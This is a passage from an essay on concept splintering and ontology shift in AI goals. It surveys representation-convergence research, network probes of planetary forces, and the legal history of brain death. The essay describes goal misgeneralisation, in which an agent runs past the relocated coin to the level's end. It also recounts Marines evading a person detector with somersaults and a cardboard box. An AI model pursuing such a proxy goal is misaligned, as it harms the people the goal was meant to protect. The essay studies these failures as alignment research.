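To illustrate this, Armstrong adapted the old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He told the AI model Claude about a scientist who defines human beings by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this fellow isn't human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was human. It recalled Plato and Diogenes and advised the listener to find a plucked bird, but it didn't consider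 that the fellow might be one.

We can't learn much about Claude from one misleading prompt, and Armstrong accepts that people who heard only this description would probably make the same mistake. A commenter added that people who saw the chicken would have far more information than the few words Claude received. The example does show how much the answer depends on which features are described. "Small, pale and stupid" accurately describes a plucked chicken but omits the fact that would show it isn't human.

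### Objections

The definition of splintering relies on "natural" versions of a goal, but Armstrong doesn't define "natural" precisely. He needs some such restriction because, without it, "count all human beings except this one" would be as good a version as "count all human beings", and every goal would splinter as soon as the machine met one new person. He suggests that natural versions are simple ones, but acknowledges that simplicity depends on how the model represents things. A rule about temperature may be simpler if the model records temperature than if it records only the difference from a standard temperature. Similarly, Goodman's speaker of "grue" needs a more complicated definition of "green" than we do.

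Natural latents might provide a better standard, at least for concepts that meet their conditions. Which rules a particular system learns easily is a poor guide to how people want to extend "human being". *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) finds that systems can extend a rule differently even when two features were equally correlated in their training data.

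One commenter objected that Armstrong's 2020 account links distribution shift too closely to ontology shift. In most neural networks, as in AIXI, the set of features stays fixed and only the probabilities change. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals fit the training environment equally well, an agent may learn the wrong one and pursue it skilfully in other environments. Their result holds even if the agent's model is never refined.

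Armstrong replied that a solution for one kind of shift may work for the other. This seems right once a machine faces a conflict, since it can stop or ask in either case, but preventing the conflict takes different safeguards for each kind of shift. The commenter also proposed defining goals only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the machine's own parts, whose meaning would not change when the machine's model improved. That avoids splintering, but it brings back the problem of the machine that shows its webcam pictures of diamonds.

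The same commenter doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous case. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree and only part of the process. Still, a machine can miss a conflict if it compares too few versions. The first two weightings in the table both exclude the emulation, so a machine that compared only those two would find no conflict and delete it. A machine also has no basis for flagging the difference between an emulation and a robot if none of its features separates them.

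People may not know the answer either. Armstrong distinguishes cases where people have clear preferences that the machine hasn't learned from cases where their preferences are incomplete. Asking people more questions helps in the first kind of case. In the second, their answers may depend on how the machine describes the case, since an accurate list of features can make an emulation sound like either a person or a file. The machine could also get different answers from a patient's family, a hospital lawyer and its own programmers, and someone would have to decide whose answer counts. Doctors and legislators have faced this problem with brain death and embryo models, and had no settled concept to consult.

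## Whether learned concepts match ours and hold outside the training data

People disagree about emulations partly because they care about different things, but some of the dispute over what should fix the meaning of "human being" is about facts. If any accurate model of the world would contain a category for human beings, AI systems trained separately should develop similar concepts. If examples are enough to fix the meaning, a system trained on ordinary pictures of people should still recognise a person in an odd position or an unfamiliar place. Researchers have tested versions of both claims, mostly on concepts simpler than "human being".

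### Do different networks have the same neighbours?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text.

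Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items each one represents similarly, because each network has its own code and their lists can't be compared number by number. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture they found its neighbours, the ten other pictures with the most similar representations, and they did the same for each caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both sets of ten. If a photograph of a nurse and its caption have four neighbours in common, that photograph scores 0.4. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher.

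Other scores use every pair of items, not just near neighbours. One of them, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses a table for each network showing how similar every item is to every other, and measures how closely the two tables match, from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can get a high score by chance. For n items, each represented by a list of d random numbers, the expected CKA between two unrelated sets of lists is roughly d/(n + d), or about 0.5 when n and d are both 1,024. Larger networks usually have longer lists, so their scores can go up even if what they have learned is no more alike.

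Deep networks also get high match scores partly by luck, because each layer has its own representation and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and reran the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set a threshold above nearly all the shuffled scores and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the real score is 0.6, for example, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

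Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For the score based on ten neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close to each other, but not in how close they place them.

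### Larger collections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this local agreement is very strong. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph's nearest neighbour may be quite unlike it, so two models can pick the same neighbour simply because the collection has nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a kneeling nurse with one of a kneeling gardener, while the language model matches the nurse's caption with one about another nurse.

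Koepke and colleagues measured what proportion of an item's ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model share. When they compared each item with 15 million others, the average score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from one or two shared neighbours per item to one for every 12 or 13 items. This is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored much higher in the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for a picture and its caption stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to the nearest 1% of all items. The researchers take this to mean that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

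Longer captions did not close the gap between vision and language models. The captions ran up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250. In the same experiment, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models when judging which pictures within a single category were most alike, but only 51–58% when ranking all the pictures together. The summary that the models agree on coarse distinctions and disagree on fine ones is therefore too simple.

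They also tested 55 language models to see whether better ones still came closer to vision models. On benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the trend from 2024. On benchmarks closer to predicting text, they partly followed it. The test used the same vision models throughout, so it can't show what happens when both kinds of model improve.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions because they use tests of different strictness. The strictest test requires two networks to put every pair of items at the same distance. An easier one requires only the same order of distances, so if one network puts "nurse" closer to "doctor" than to "mannequin", the other must too. A still easier one requires only that each item have the same neighbours in both networks. Two networks that pass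 one of these tests also pass any easier one, but may fail a stricter one.

Shi and colleagues also think that the correction for chance can hide real convergence. It relies on the best match among all pairs of layers, and how high that match is by chance depends on the representations' effective number of dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict that drop from each model separately, without comparing it with any vision model. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction. They therefore consider it an open question whether networks converge on the same distances.

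They attribute the drop in larger collections at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues describe their test in nearly the same way. The two groups disagree more about how much fine agreement "convergence" requires than about the measurements.

Researchers also dispute whether the shared structure extends beyond near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper found that networks converge in their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. A match between these trees could indicate shared structure across the whole collection, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the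 links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

A vision model and a language model that both put people near other people and far from trees have something like the category "human being" that the natural abstraction view predicts. But none of these scores measures where the category ends. A mannequin could be a shop assistant's nearest neighbour in two networks, but only one of them might classify it as human.

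### Shared world or shared data?

Networks could agree perfectly either because they found structure that exists in the world or because they learned from the same human-made material. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they mostly photograph things large enough to see, from about head height. A vision model and a language model could agree because both learned what people notice. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data is enough to explain agreement on broad categories.

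We want the concept used by a machine that protects people to match ours whatever the reason, but this explanation matters once the machine replaces its description of the world with a better one. Any accurate new description should contain the category if it exists in the world. But if the machine learned the category only because people use it, a description the machine works out for itself may leave it out.

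Similar design could also produce similar representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Untrained networks with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper concludes that training makes networks less alike and the remaining similarity comes from shared design and data.

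The first half of this conclusion follows from the numbers, at least for CKA, but the second half needs more evidence. Random networks may resemble one another because they all pass on similarities already in the text. Training could remove much of that resemblance and add a new one based on what the text is about. A single score combines both kinds of resemblance, so it could fall even if training added the second kind.

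Studying networks that learned from something else is a better way to rule out photographs and captions as the cause. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models that predict how molecules, materials and proteins behave. Some take the positions of atoms as input, while others take chemical formulas written as strings of letters, or sequences of amino acids. Much of their training data came from physics simulations.

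Models with different inputs had clearly related representations of small molecules. Some pairs of a string-based model and a model of atomic positions scored higher on similarity than any pair of vision and language models had in 2024. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. This is some of the strongest evidence that learners develop similar representations because they learn about the same world.

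This evidence has limits. For these small molecules, a formula written as a string contains almost the same information as the positions of the atoms, which is not true of a caption and a photograph. Scientists also chose the molecules and the simulation methods. Training data mattered more than model design. Two versions of a model called MACE had nearly identical structures, but one was trained on small molecules and the other on materials, and their representations were far apart.

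*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to all such comparisons. Two networks can have matching internal states even if nothing determines what those states represent. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs whenever a network receives a picture of a person, and also when it receives a picture of a lifelike mannequin. The state might represent "person", in which case the network is mistaken about the mannequin, or it might represent "person or mannequin", in which case the network is correct both times. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't help us decide which it represents. The paper argues that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis needs a criterion for what a state represents, perhaps based on the tasks that a network uses its representations for.

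An experiment could test whether networks learn our concepts from the world itself or from data that people chose and described. It would train a network on records that people did not select or describe, such as years of continuous radar or air-pressure readings from a city. If the network had a variable for people that also picked out those who were asleep or in wheelchairs, shared photographs and captions could not explain the match, and this should persuade a critic of the natural abstraction view. If such networks kept getting better at prediction but divided people into other groupings, or had no variable for people at all, the view's supporters should lose confidence.

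### Similarity judgments by people and machines

Networks could agree with one another and still differ from us. To compare networks with people, psychologists use an odd-one-out task, in which a participant picks the one of three objects that is least like the other two. The largest collection, THINGS, contains 4.7 million such judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). These objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of the possible sets.

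Researchers can use the answers to work out which features people rely on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues gave two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, the same task. They summarised each model's judgments with 66 features, and did the same for people's judgments. Many of the models' features were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern. The models' features matched those derived from human judgments well, and also matched activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces and places.

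*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives a measure of how much agreement to expect. People agree with one another only about 68% of the time on these questions, compared with 33% for random guessing. The language model LLaMA3-70B, which had learned its concepts from text, correctly predicted people's choices less than 68% of the time and differed from them most on features that depend on how things look.

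These were early models by today's standards, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about current ones. The main limit is that the task measures only relative similarity. If someone picks the teapot as the odd one out from a man, a mannequin and a teapot, they are judging the mannequin to be more like the man than the teapot is, which everybody already accepts. They could do so whether or not they would count the mannequin as a human being. And because language models learn from what people write about objects, their agreement with people can't show that their concepts come from the world rather than from the writing.

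### Planets and forces

Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the same orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. This is a simple historical case of ontology shift, because astronomers began to describe the same motion in terms of masses and forces. Two groups have used it to study which quantities a neural network learns without being given them.

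In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then asked whether the network had discovered anything like Newton's law.

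They reasoned that a learner that already represents forces should need only a little training to predict them. They briefly trained the network on the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems, and used a computer to search for the simplest formula that fitted its predictions. The true strength is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance at all. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, so the test was not too hard.

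Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks on the moves of millions of games, and nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal. When the researchers trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board were exactly those on the real one. The network had kept the information about the board that it needed to predict the next move. A network that learns to predict what people write might likewise keep only the information about people that it needs to predict the next word.

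However, the same experiments show that a network's incomplete knowledge of the board can help it with new questions. A transformer network that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces on the board 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

The researchers also tried three general-purpose AI models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in five solar systems and the strength of the force at ten of the 450 points in each, but did not say that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. The test was small, and developers have since released much more capable models.

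*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the planet network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary label, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, its internal map of space was still too inaccurate to calculate distances well, and without accurate distances it could not find the force. Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that the networks learned to recover from mistakes.

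The result then depended on how many past positions a network received. When it received the last 100, its internal numbers represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, they represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

We can see why from the equation that links three successive positions. For a short time step Δt,

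next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun whose pull gives it an acceleration of 1. It is now at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.98007, −0.19867). Without the acceleration, the equation puts it next at (1.01993, 0.19867). The acceleration towards the sun subtracts 0.04 from the first number, which gives (0.97993, 0.19867), close to the true position of (0.98007, 0.19867). A network that correctly predicts the third position from only two has therefore, in effect, calculated the acceleration, and so the force on a planet of given mass. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

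Both descriptions predict the orbits, and the one based on ellipses was more accurate over long periods because small errors affect it less. This counts against the idea that better prediction alone leads a learner to the description we consider deeper. A supporter of natural categories could reply that ellipses are also a human concept. They resemble a natural latent, since an ellipse's size and shape stay the same throughout the orbit and can be worked out from either half of it, while force changes from moment to moment. But the natural latents theorem does not determine which of several good descriptions a particular machine will use. In this experiment, that depended on the length of the machine's memory.

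Of the experiments in this area, these bear most directly on ontology shift, because the orbits stay the same and only the quantities that describe them differ. If someone had defined a goal using one network's variable for force, a version with a longer memory might have had only a rough counterpart to that variable. Another limit, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they found forces and ellipses because they knew what to look for. Researchers would have no list of candidates to check if a machine described people in an unfamiliar way.

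Neither group gave a network a goal and then changed the network's description of the world. Researchers could do this with the same planets by training a network with a short memory to keep a spacecraft where the force is weak, then lengthening its memory and letting it relearn the orbits without further instruction about the goal. If the spacecraft stayed where the force is weak, that would support Paul Christiano's view that learned concepts adjust by themselves when the physics changes. If the network began steering the spacecraft toward something that had only coincided with a weak force during training, such as a certain part of the ellipse, that would be a clear example for people who expect goals to need explicit rebinding.

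### People a system did not recognise

Most failures outside the training data involve only distribution shift, meaning that the new cases differ from the training cases. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

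In that game, "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the training levels equally well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why a system might learn the wrong rule even when the training data favour the right one. They rely on a theory of how a learner that follows the rules of probability weighs accuracy against simplicity. In this theory, each candidate rule has a loss ℓ, which is its average error per example, and a complexity λ (lambda). After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a simple rule over a complex one is approximately

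(λ_complex − λ_simple) × log n − n × (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

Suppose the simple rule for "human being" is "upright figure in clothes". It fails on the occasional mannequin in the training pictures, which raises its average loss by 0.001, but its complexity is lower by 10. With 10,000 pictures, the simple rule's advantage from lower complexity is about 92 (10 × ln 10,000), while its extra loss totals only 10 (0.001 × 10,000), so the learner is overwhelmingly likely to learn the simple rule. The correct rule becomes more likely only after about 117,000 pictures. Before that point, adding a few more pictures of the same kind would not change the result, but adding enough mannequins would, because each one raises the simple rule's loss.

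These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. It also describes an ideal learner, and engineers train real networks by a procedure that only partly resembles ideal learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for a research programme and report no new experiment. But their argument gives a reason to worry about rare cases even when the labels are correct.

A system trained to detect people can miss them when they behave differently from the people in its training data. In 2023, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described a test in which US Marines tried to approach such a system undetected. Its engineers had trained it on Marines walking around normally. In the test, some Marines reportedly turned somersaults and others hid under a cardboard box, and the system did not detect them.

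A system that misses a somersaulting man in full view has probably learned to look for the outline of someone walking. To detect a man hidden under a box, the system would have had to infer his presence from the box moving by itself. A human guard could do this because guards know what people can do as well as what they look like. The Marines were also looking for ways to fool the system, much as strong search would. Scharre's account is an anecdote with no error rate, so we can't use it to estimate how common such failures are.

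In the other incident, in March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as she was. Each time the classification changed, the system also discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path correctly.

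The crash had causes besides a learned concept. People wrote the rules that tied pedestrians to crosswalks and that discarded the record of Herzberg's movement. The safety driver was not watching the road, and Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking. A rule to slow down for any large object that might enter the car's path would have worked even if the system did not know she was a human being.

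The somersaulting Marine and the woman with a bicycle were plainly people under the existing meaning of "human being", and a camera or radar could have recorded others like them during training. Both incidents are therefore evidence about distribution shift, not ontology shift. More varied training data could have prevented much of the trouble. Both systems are also old, and detectors have improved since.

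### When models agree because they all fail

One possible safeguard is to use several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a case is unfamiliar, as Stuart Armstrong suggests for goals that splinter. Edamadaka and colleagues found a problem with relying on this. Most of their models that take atomic positions as input had trained on solid materials, so the researchers also tested them on molecules, which were far outside that training data. Materials and molecules were both described as lists of atoms and their positions, so this too is a test of distribution shift.

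On familiar materials, the better models had similar representations, while each weak model went wrong in a different way. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information, and the model examined most closely made larger errors in its energy predictions. The models agreed less about near neighbours on the molecules than on the materials, but they agreed more by measures that use the whole collection, because their representations contained so little information that could differ.

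A safeguard that relied on overall agreement between models could show no problem when every model had failed. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the models are right, because they can converge either by finding the same structure or by all missing it. To tell which has happened, researchers have to check the models' answers against something independent, such as a measured energy.

The same kind of check would help settle how far examples can fix the meaning of "human being". Engineers could train a series of detectors on increasingly varied pictures of people, none of them wheelchair users, and then test each detector on pictures of wheelchair users. If the errors shrank towards zero as the training pictures became more varied, people who doubt that examples are enough would have less reason to worry about clear cases. If the errors stayed high, and leaving out other groups had the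 same effect, people who think examples are enough would have to accept that a system learns little about kinds of people missing from its training data. The engineers could mark every answer in this test because everyone agrees that wheelchair users are human beings, but they could not mark answers about emulations this way because there is no such agreement about them.

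## Whether the old concept settles new cases: death and human embryos

Doctors, judges and legislators have had to classify patients whose hearts were still beating after their brains had stopped working, and clusters of cells that resemble embryos but were made without a sperm fertilising an egg. In each case, a new technology separated features that had always gone together. Nobody has yet had to rule on whether a whole-brain emulation is a human being.

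For each case, we can ask whether people would still disagree if they knew all the biology. If they would agree, there was an answer to discover. If they would still disagree, the old concept may have left the case open, as Waismann thought, or one side may have misunderstood a concept that does settle it. We can't always tell which from the biology.

### When heartbeat and brain function came apart

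Without machines, a person's heart, lungs and brain stop working within minutes of one another. If the heart stops, the brain dies for lack of blood, and if the brain stops, breathing stops and then the heart does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the mechanical ventilators of the 1950s could keep the heart and lungs working after a brain injury that would once have stopped them.

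Courts had never needed to say which of these failures was death. Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) describes an Arkansas case in which a car accident killed a husband at the scene and left his wife in a coma for 17 days. Someone with an interest in the case argued that both had lost the power to will at the same instant and so had died together. In 1958 the state's supreme court refused to hear medical evidence for this because it considered it settled that a breathing person is not dead.

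The Harvard committee wanted to count some such patients as dead. Doctors would first rule out sedative drugs and a very low body temperature. They would then check that the patient did not react even to intense pain, had no reflexes, and made no attempt to breathe when the ventilator was off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the result. Doctors would repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

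The committee gave two practical reasons for a new criterion. Patients in irreversible coma were a burden on their families and occupied hospital beds that others needed, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. The committee also advised doctors to declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator, explaining that otherwise they would be switching it off on someone who was still alive under the law of the time.

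This looks like a decision, but the report also treats the new criterion as a medical finding. American courts regarded death as a question of fact for doctors, so the committee thought no new statute would be needed if doctors agreed. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, later left the definition of death to philosophers and theologians but considered the criteria for it a technical matter.

### One law with two criteria

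*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes how surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, who had a severe brain injury, without his family's consent in May 1968. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the grounds that Tucker was already dead because his brain had stopped working. Kansas had passed a statute in 1970 that allowed doctors to determine death by either the heart and lungs or the brain. Other states chose different wordings, and people worried that the same patient could be dead in one state and alive in another.

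The Uniform Determination of Death Act was meant to settle when a person is legally dead. A national body of state law commissioners drafted it in 1980, a presidential commission recommended it in 1981, and it is now law in 37 states. Under the Act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. The brain stem controls breathing and many reflexes.

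The drafters did not explain how the two criteria were related, because an explanation might have lost them support. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death has to work in every case, not just in most. They proposed a statute that defined all death as death of the brain and treated a stopped heart only as evidence of it, and only when no machine was supporting the patient.

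These proposals gave the same answer in nearly every case before ventilators. We can compare them on five patients, assuming that each has permanently lost whatever the description says is missing:

| Patient | Circulation and breathing, even by machine | Every function of the brain | Consciousness, breathing and brain-stem reflexes | Consciousness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat for a day, no machines | dead | dead | dead | dead |
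| No brain function at all, on a ventilator | alive | dead | dead | dead |
| The same, but the brain still releases one hormone | alive | alive | dead | dead |
| Never conscious, but breathes without help | alive | alive | alive | dead |
| Conscious, but paralysed and on a ventilator | alive | alive | alive | alive |

This is splintering in Armstrong's sense. The philosopher Robert Veatch defended the view in the last column in the 1970s because he thought consciousness was what mattered about being human. Others replied that nobody doubts a frog survives the removal of part of its brain, and asked why a human being should be different. The presidential commission rejected Veatch's view because doctors could not reliably test for death in this sense and because it departed too far from what people had always meant by death.

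### "All functions of the entire brain"

Patients like the third one in the table exist. According to the President's Council on Bioethics report *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008), some people who satisfy every standard test for brain death still release a hormone that controls how much urine they produce. On a literal reading of the Act, these people are alive, but doctors declare them dead.

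The Council also reviewed evidence against the main biological argument for the criterion. Bernat and his colleagues argued in 1981 that the brain integrates the body, so a person without a working brain is no longer an organism but a collection of organs. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected more than a hundred cases in which patients' bodies kept functioning for over a week after a diagnosis of brain death, one of them for more than twenty years. Such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections and regulate their own chemistry. Children have grown and gone through puberty in this condition, and pregnant women have carried a fetus successfully.

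Critics replied that doctors may have misdiagnosed some patients, and that such cases are very rare compared with those in which the heart soon stops. The Council pointed out that hospitals seldom keep treating such patients, so nobody knows how many would survive. Even a few correct diagnoses are enough to show that a body can remain integrated without a working brain.

Most of the Council accepted that the old argument was in serious doubt, but they kept the criterion and gave a new argument for it. In this account, a living organism sustains itself by interacting with its surroundings. It is open to the world, it can act on the world to get what it needs, and it has a drive to do so. An unconscious patient who breathes without help still shows this drive, and a conscious patient is alive even if a machine does the breathing. Someone who has permanently lost both consciousness and the ability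 to breathe without help has died, even if a ventilator makes this hard to see.

A minority held that nobody can be certain whether these patients are dead, and that we should therefore treat them as alive. They followed the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1974 that a definition can't substitute for knowledge. Jonas still thought doctors could switch off the ventilators, because it is wrong to prolong the life of a body without a brain, and he saw no need to redefine death to justify this.

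Both sides on the Council had the same medical evidence, but they disagreed about whether healing a wound counts as the work of the organism as a whole or only of its parts. The majority gives breathing a special status because it expresses a need of the whole animal. But fighting an infection is also a response to an outside threat to the whole animal, and no further measurement would show why breathing should count and fighting an infection should not.

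### The attempt to revise the Act

In 2020 the commissioners who had drafted the Act began trying to update it. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists their questions, including whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" and what to do about hormone production. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes two of the proposals. One would have kept the whole-brain criterion but allowed doctors to ignore hormone production. The other would have dropped "all functions" and required only the permanent loss of consciousness, unaided breathing and brain-stem reflexes, as in the third definition in the table.

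In *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, the National Catholic Bioethics Center objected to a draft that mentioned "permanent coma". It argued that a person in a coma has brain activity by definition and is therefore alive. The Harvard committee had used "coma" for patients with no detectable brain activity, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. But the Center would presumably still have objected if the draft had used a different word.

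The commissioners paused the work in 2023 without agreeing, so the 1980 wording remains. They said they would continue to hope that "mid-level principles will become apparent". According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, the revision failed because the commissioners learned that the brain does not hold the body together as the Act's drafters had believed. If so, better biology made the disagreement worse by removing an argument that had allowed people with different ideas of death to accept the same criterion.

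The law also varies from place to place, despite the word "uniform." In New Jersey, a person with a religious objection to brain death can require doctors to wait until the heart and lungs stop before declaring death, as *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains. Indian law bases brain death on the brain stem alone, and *Brain Stem Death* (Debroy, 2026) reports on new national guidelines for certifying brain-stem failure. A machine that learned the word "dead" from hospital records would learn somewhat different concepts in different places, even if the patients' bodies were alike.

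### Permanent or irreversible

Molina Pérez (2022), in *Brain death debates*, distinguishes three things people might mean when they say a function has ended: no possible technology could restore it, nobody could restore it with the means available, or somebody could restore it but nobody will. In the second sense, a man whose heart stopped in 1850 could be dead even though a man in the same condition today would not be, because nobody in 1850 knew how to restart a heart. In the third sense, a man can be dead because he refused resuscitation.

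In 2019, researchers pumped fluid through the brains of pigs four hours after decapitation and found that some of the neurons could still respond to an electric current. Experiments like this can show which losses are reversible, but not whether death should depend on what is possible in principle, on what the nearest hospital can do, or on what the patient wanted.

A transplant procedure called normothermic regional perfusion has recently made this question urgent. Doctors withdraw life support, wait for the patient's heart to stop, and declare the patient dead a few minutes later. They then use a pump to restart blood flow to the organs, which keeps them in better condition for transplantation, and clamp the vessels that lead to the head. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that the US transplant system approved its first national policy on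 the procedure on 6 November 2026, to take effect a month later. The policy will also require surgeons to cut openings in the clamped vessels so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away before it reaches the brain.

The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan told NPR that her colleagues had seen signs of life when blood did reach the brain. Surgeons can check whether the new precautions prevent this by measuring the blood flow. But the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross raises an objection that applies even if the precautions work perfectly. Doctors declared the patient dead because nobody was going to restart the circulation, and then somebody restarted it. Keeping blood from the head answers her objection if all death is death of the brain, as Bernat proposed, but not if the end of circulation is death in its own right. In 1980 the law's drafters chose not to say which they meant.

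### Did doctors find a fact or make a rule?

Many people think that death is a natural event and that the Harvard committee found a better way to detect it. They would say that ventilators hid the event and that examining the brain gave doctors a second way to detect it. McGee, Gardiner and Jansen cite a related point by Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, a member of the President's Council, that if the definition of death had really changed, people today would no longer be talking about the same natural phenomenon as their grandparents. On this view, the word "death" works as Putnam thought "water" does, and people in 1950 could have been wrong about which patients had died.

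Some of the history fits this view. Nobody disputes that a body is dead once it has decayed, and no legislator could change that. The discovery that such patients can heal wounds and grow counted against a particular theory of death, much as an experiment can count against a theory in chemistry. The Council kept the criterion after the argument for it failed, but that isn't necessarily suspicious, since people were sure that water was one substance before they had a correct theory of why.

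However, chemists could test their new theory of water on fresh samples, and anyone who rejected it would have made wrong predictions. The two sides of the Council make the same predictions about every patient, including hormone levels, healing and lack of recovery. If there is a hidden fact about which side is right, it makes no difference to anything a doctor could observe.

The opposite reply is that the purposes of the law decided the matter. The Harvard committee's two reasons support this, and so does the legal analysis *Brain Death*, which points out that inheritance law can tolerate some arbitrariness about the time of death as long as there is a sound rule. Molina Pérez and two colleagues, one of them Bernat, found that the Act even uses "cessation of functions" in two senses. A patient whose circulation depends on a machine still counts as having circulation, but a patient whose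 ventilator starts each breath in place of the brain stem counts as having lost that brain function. Molina Pérez sees two options for legislators. They could admit that death in the law is partly a legal fiction, or choose a single criterion and accept the disruption to either medical practice or transplantation.

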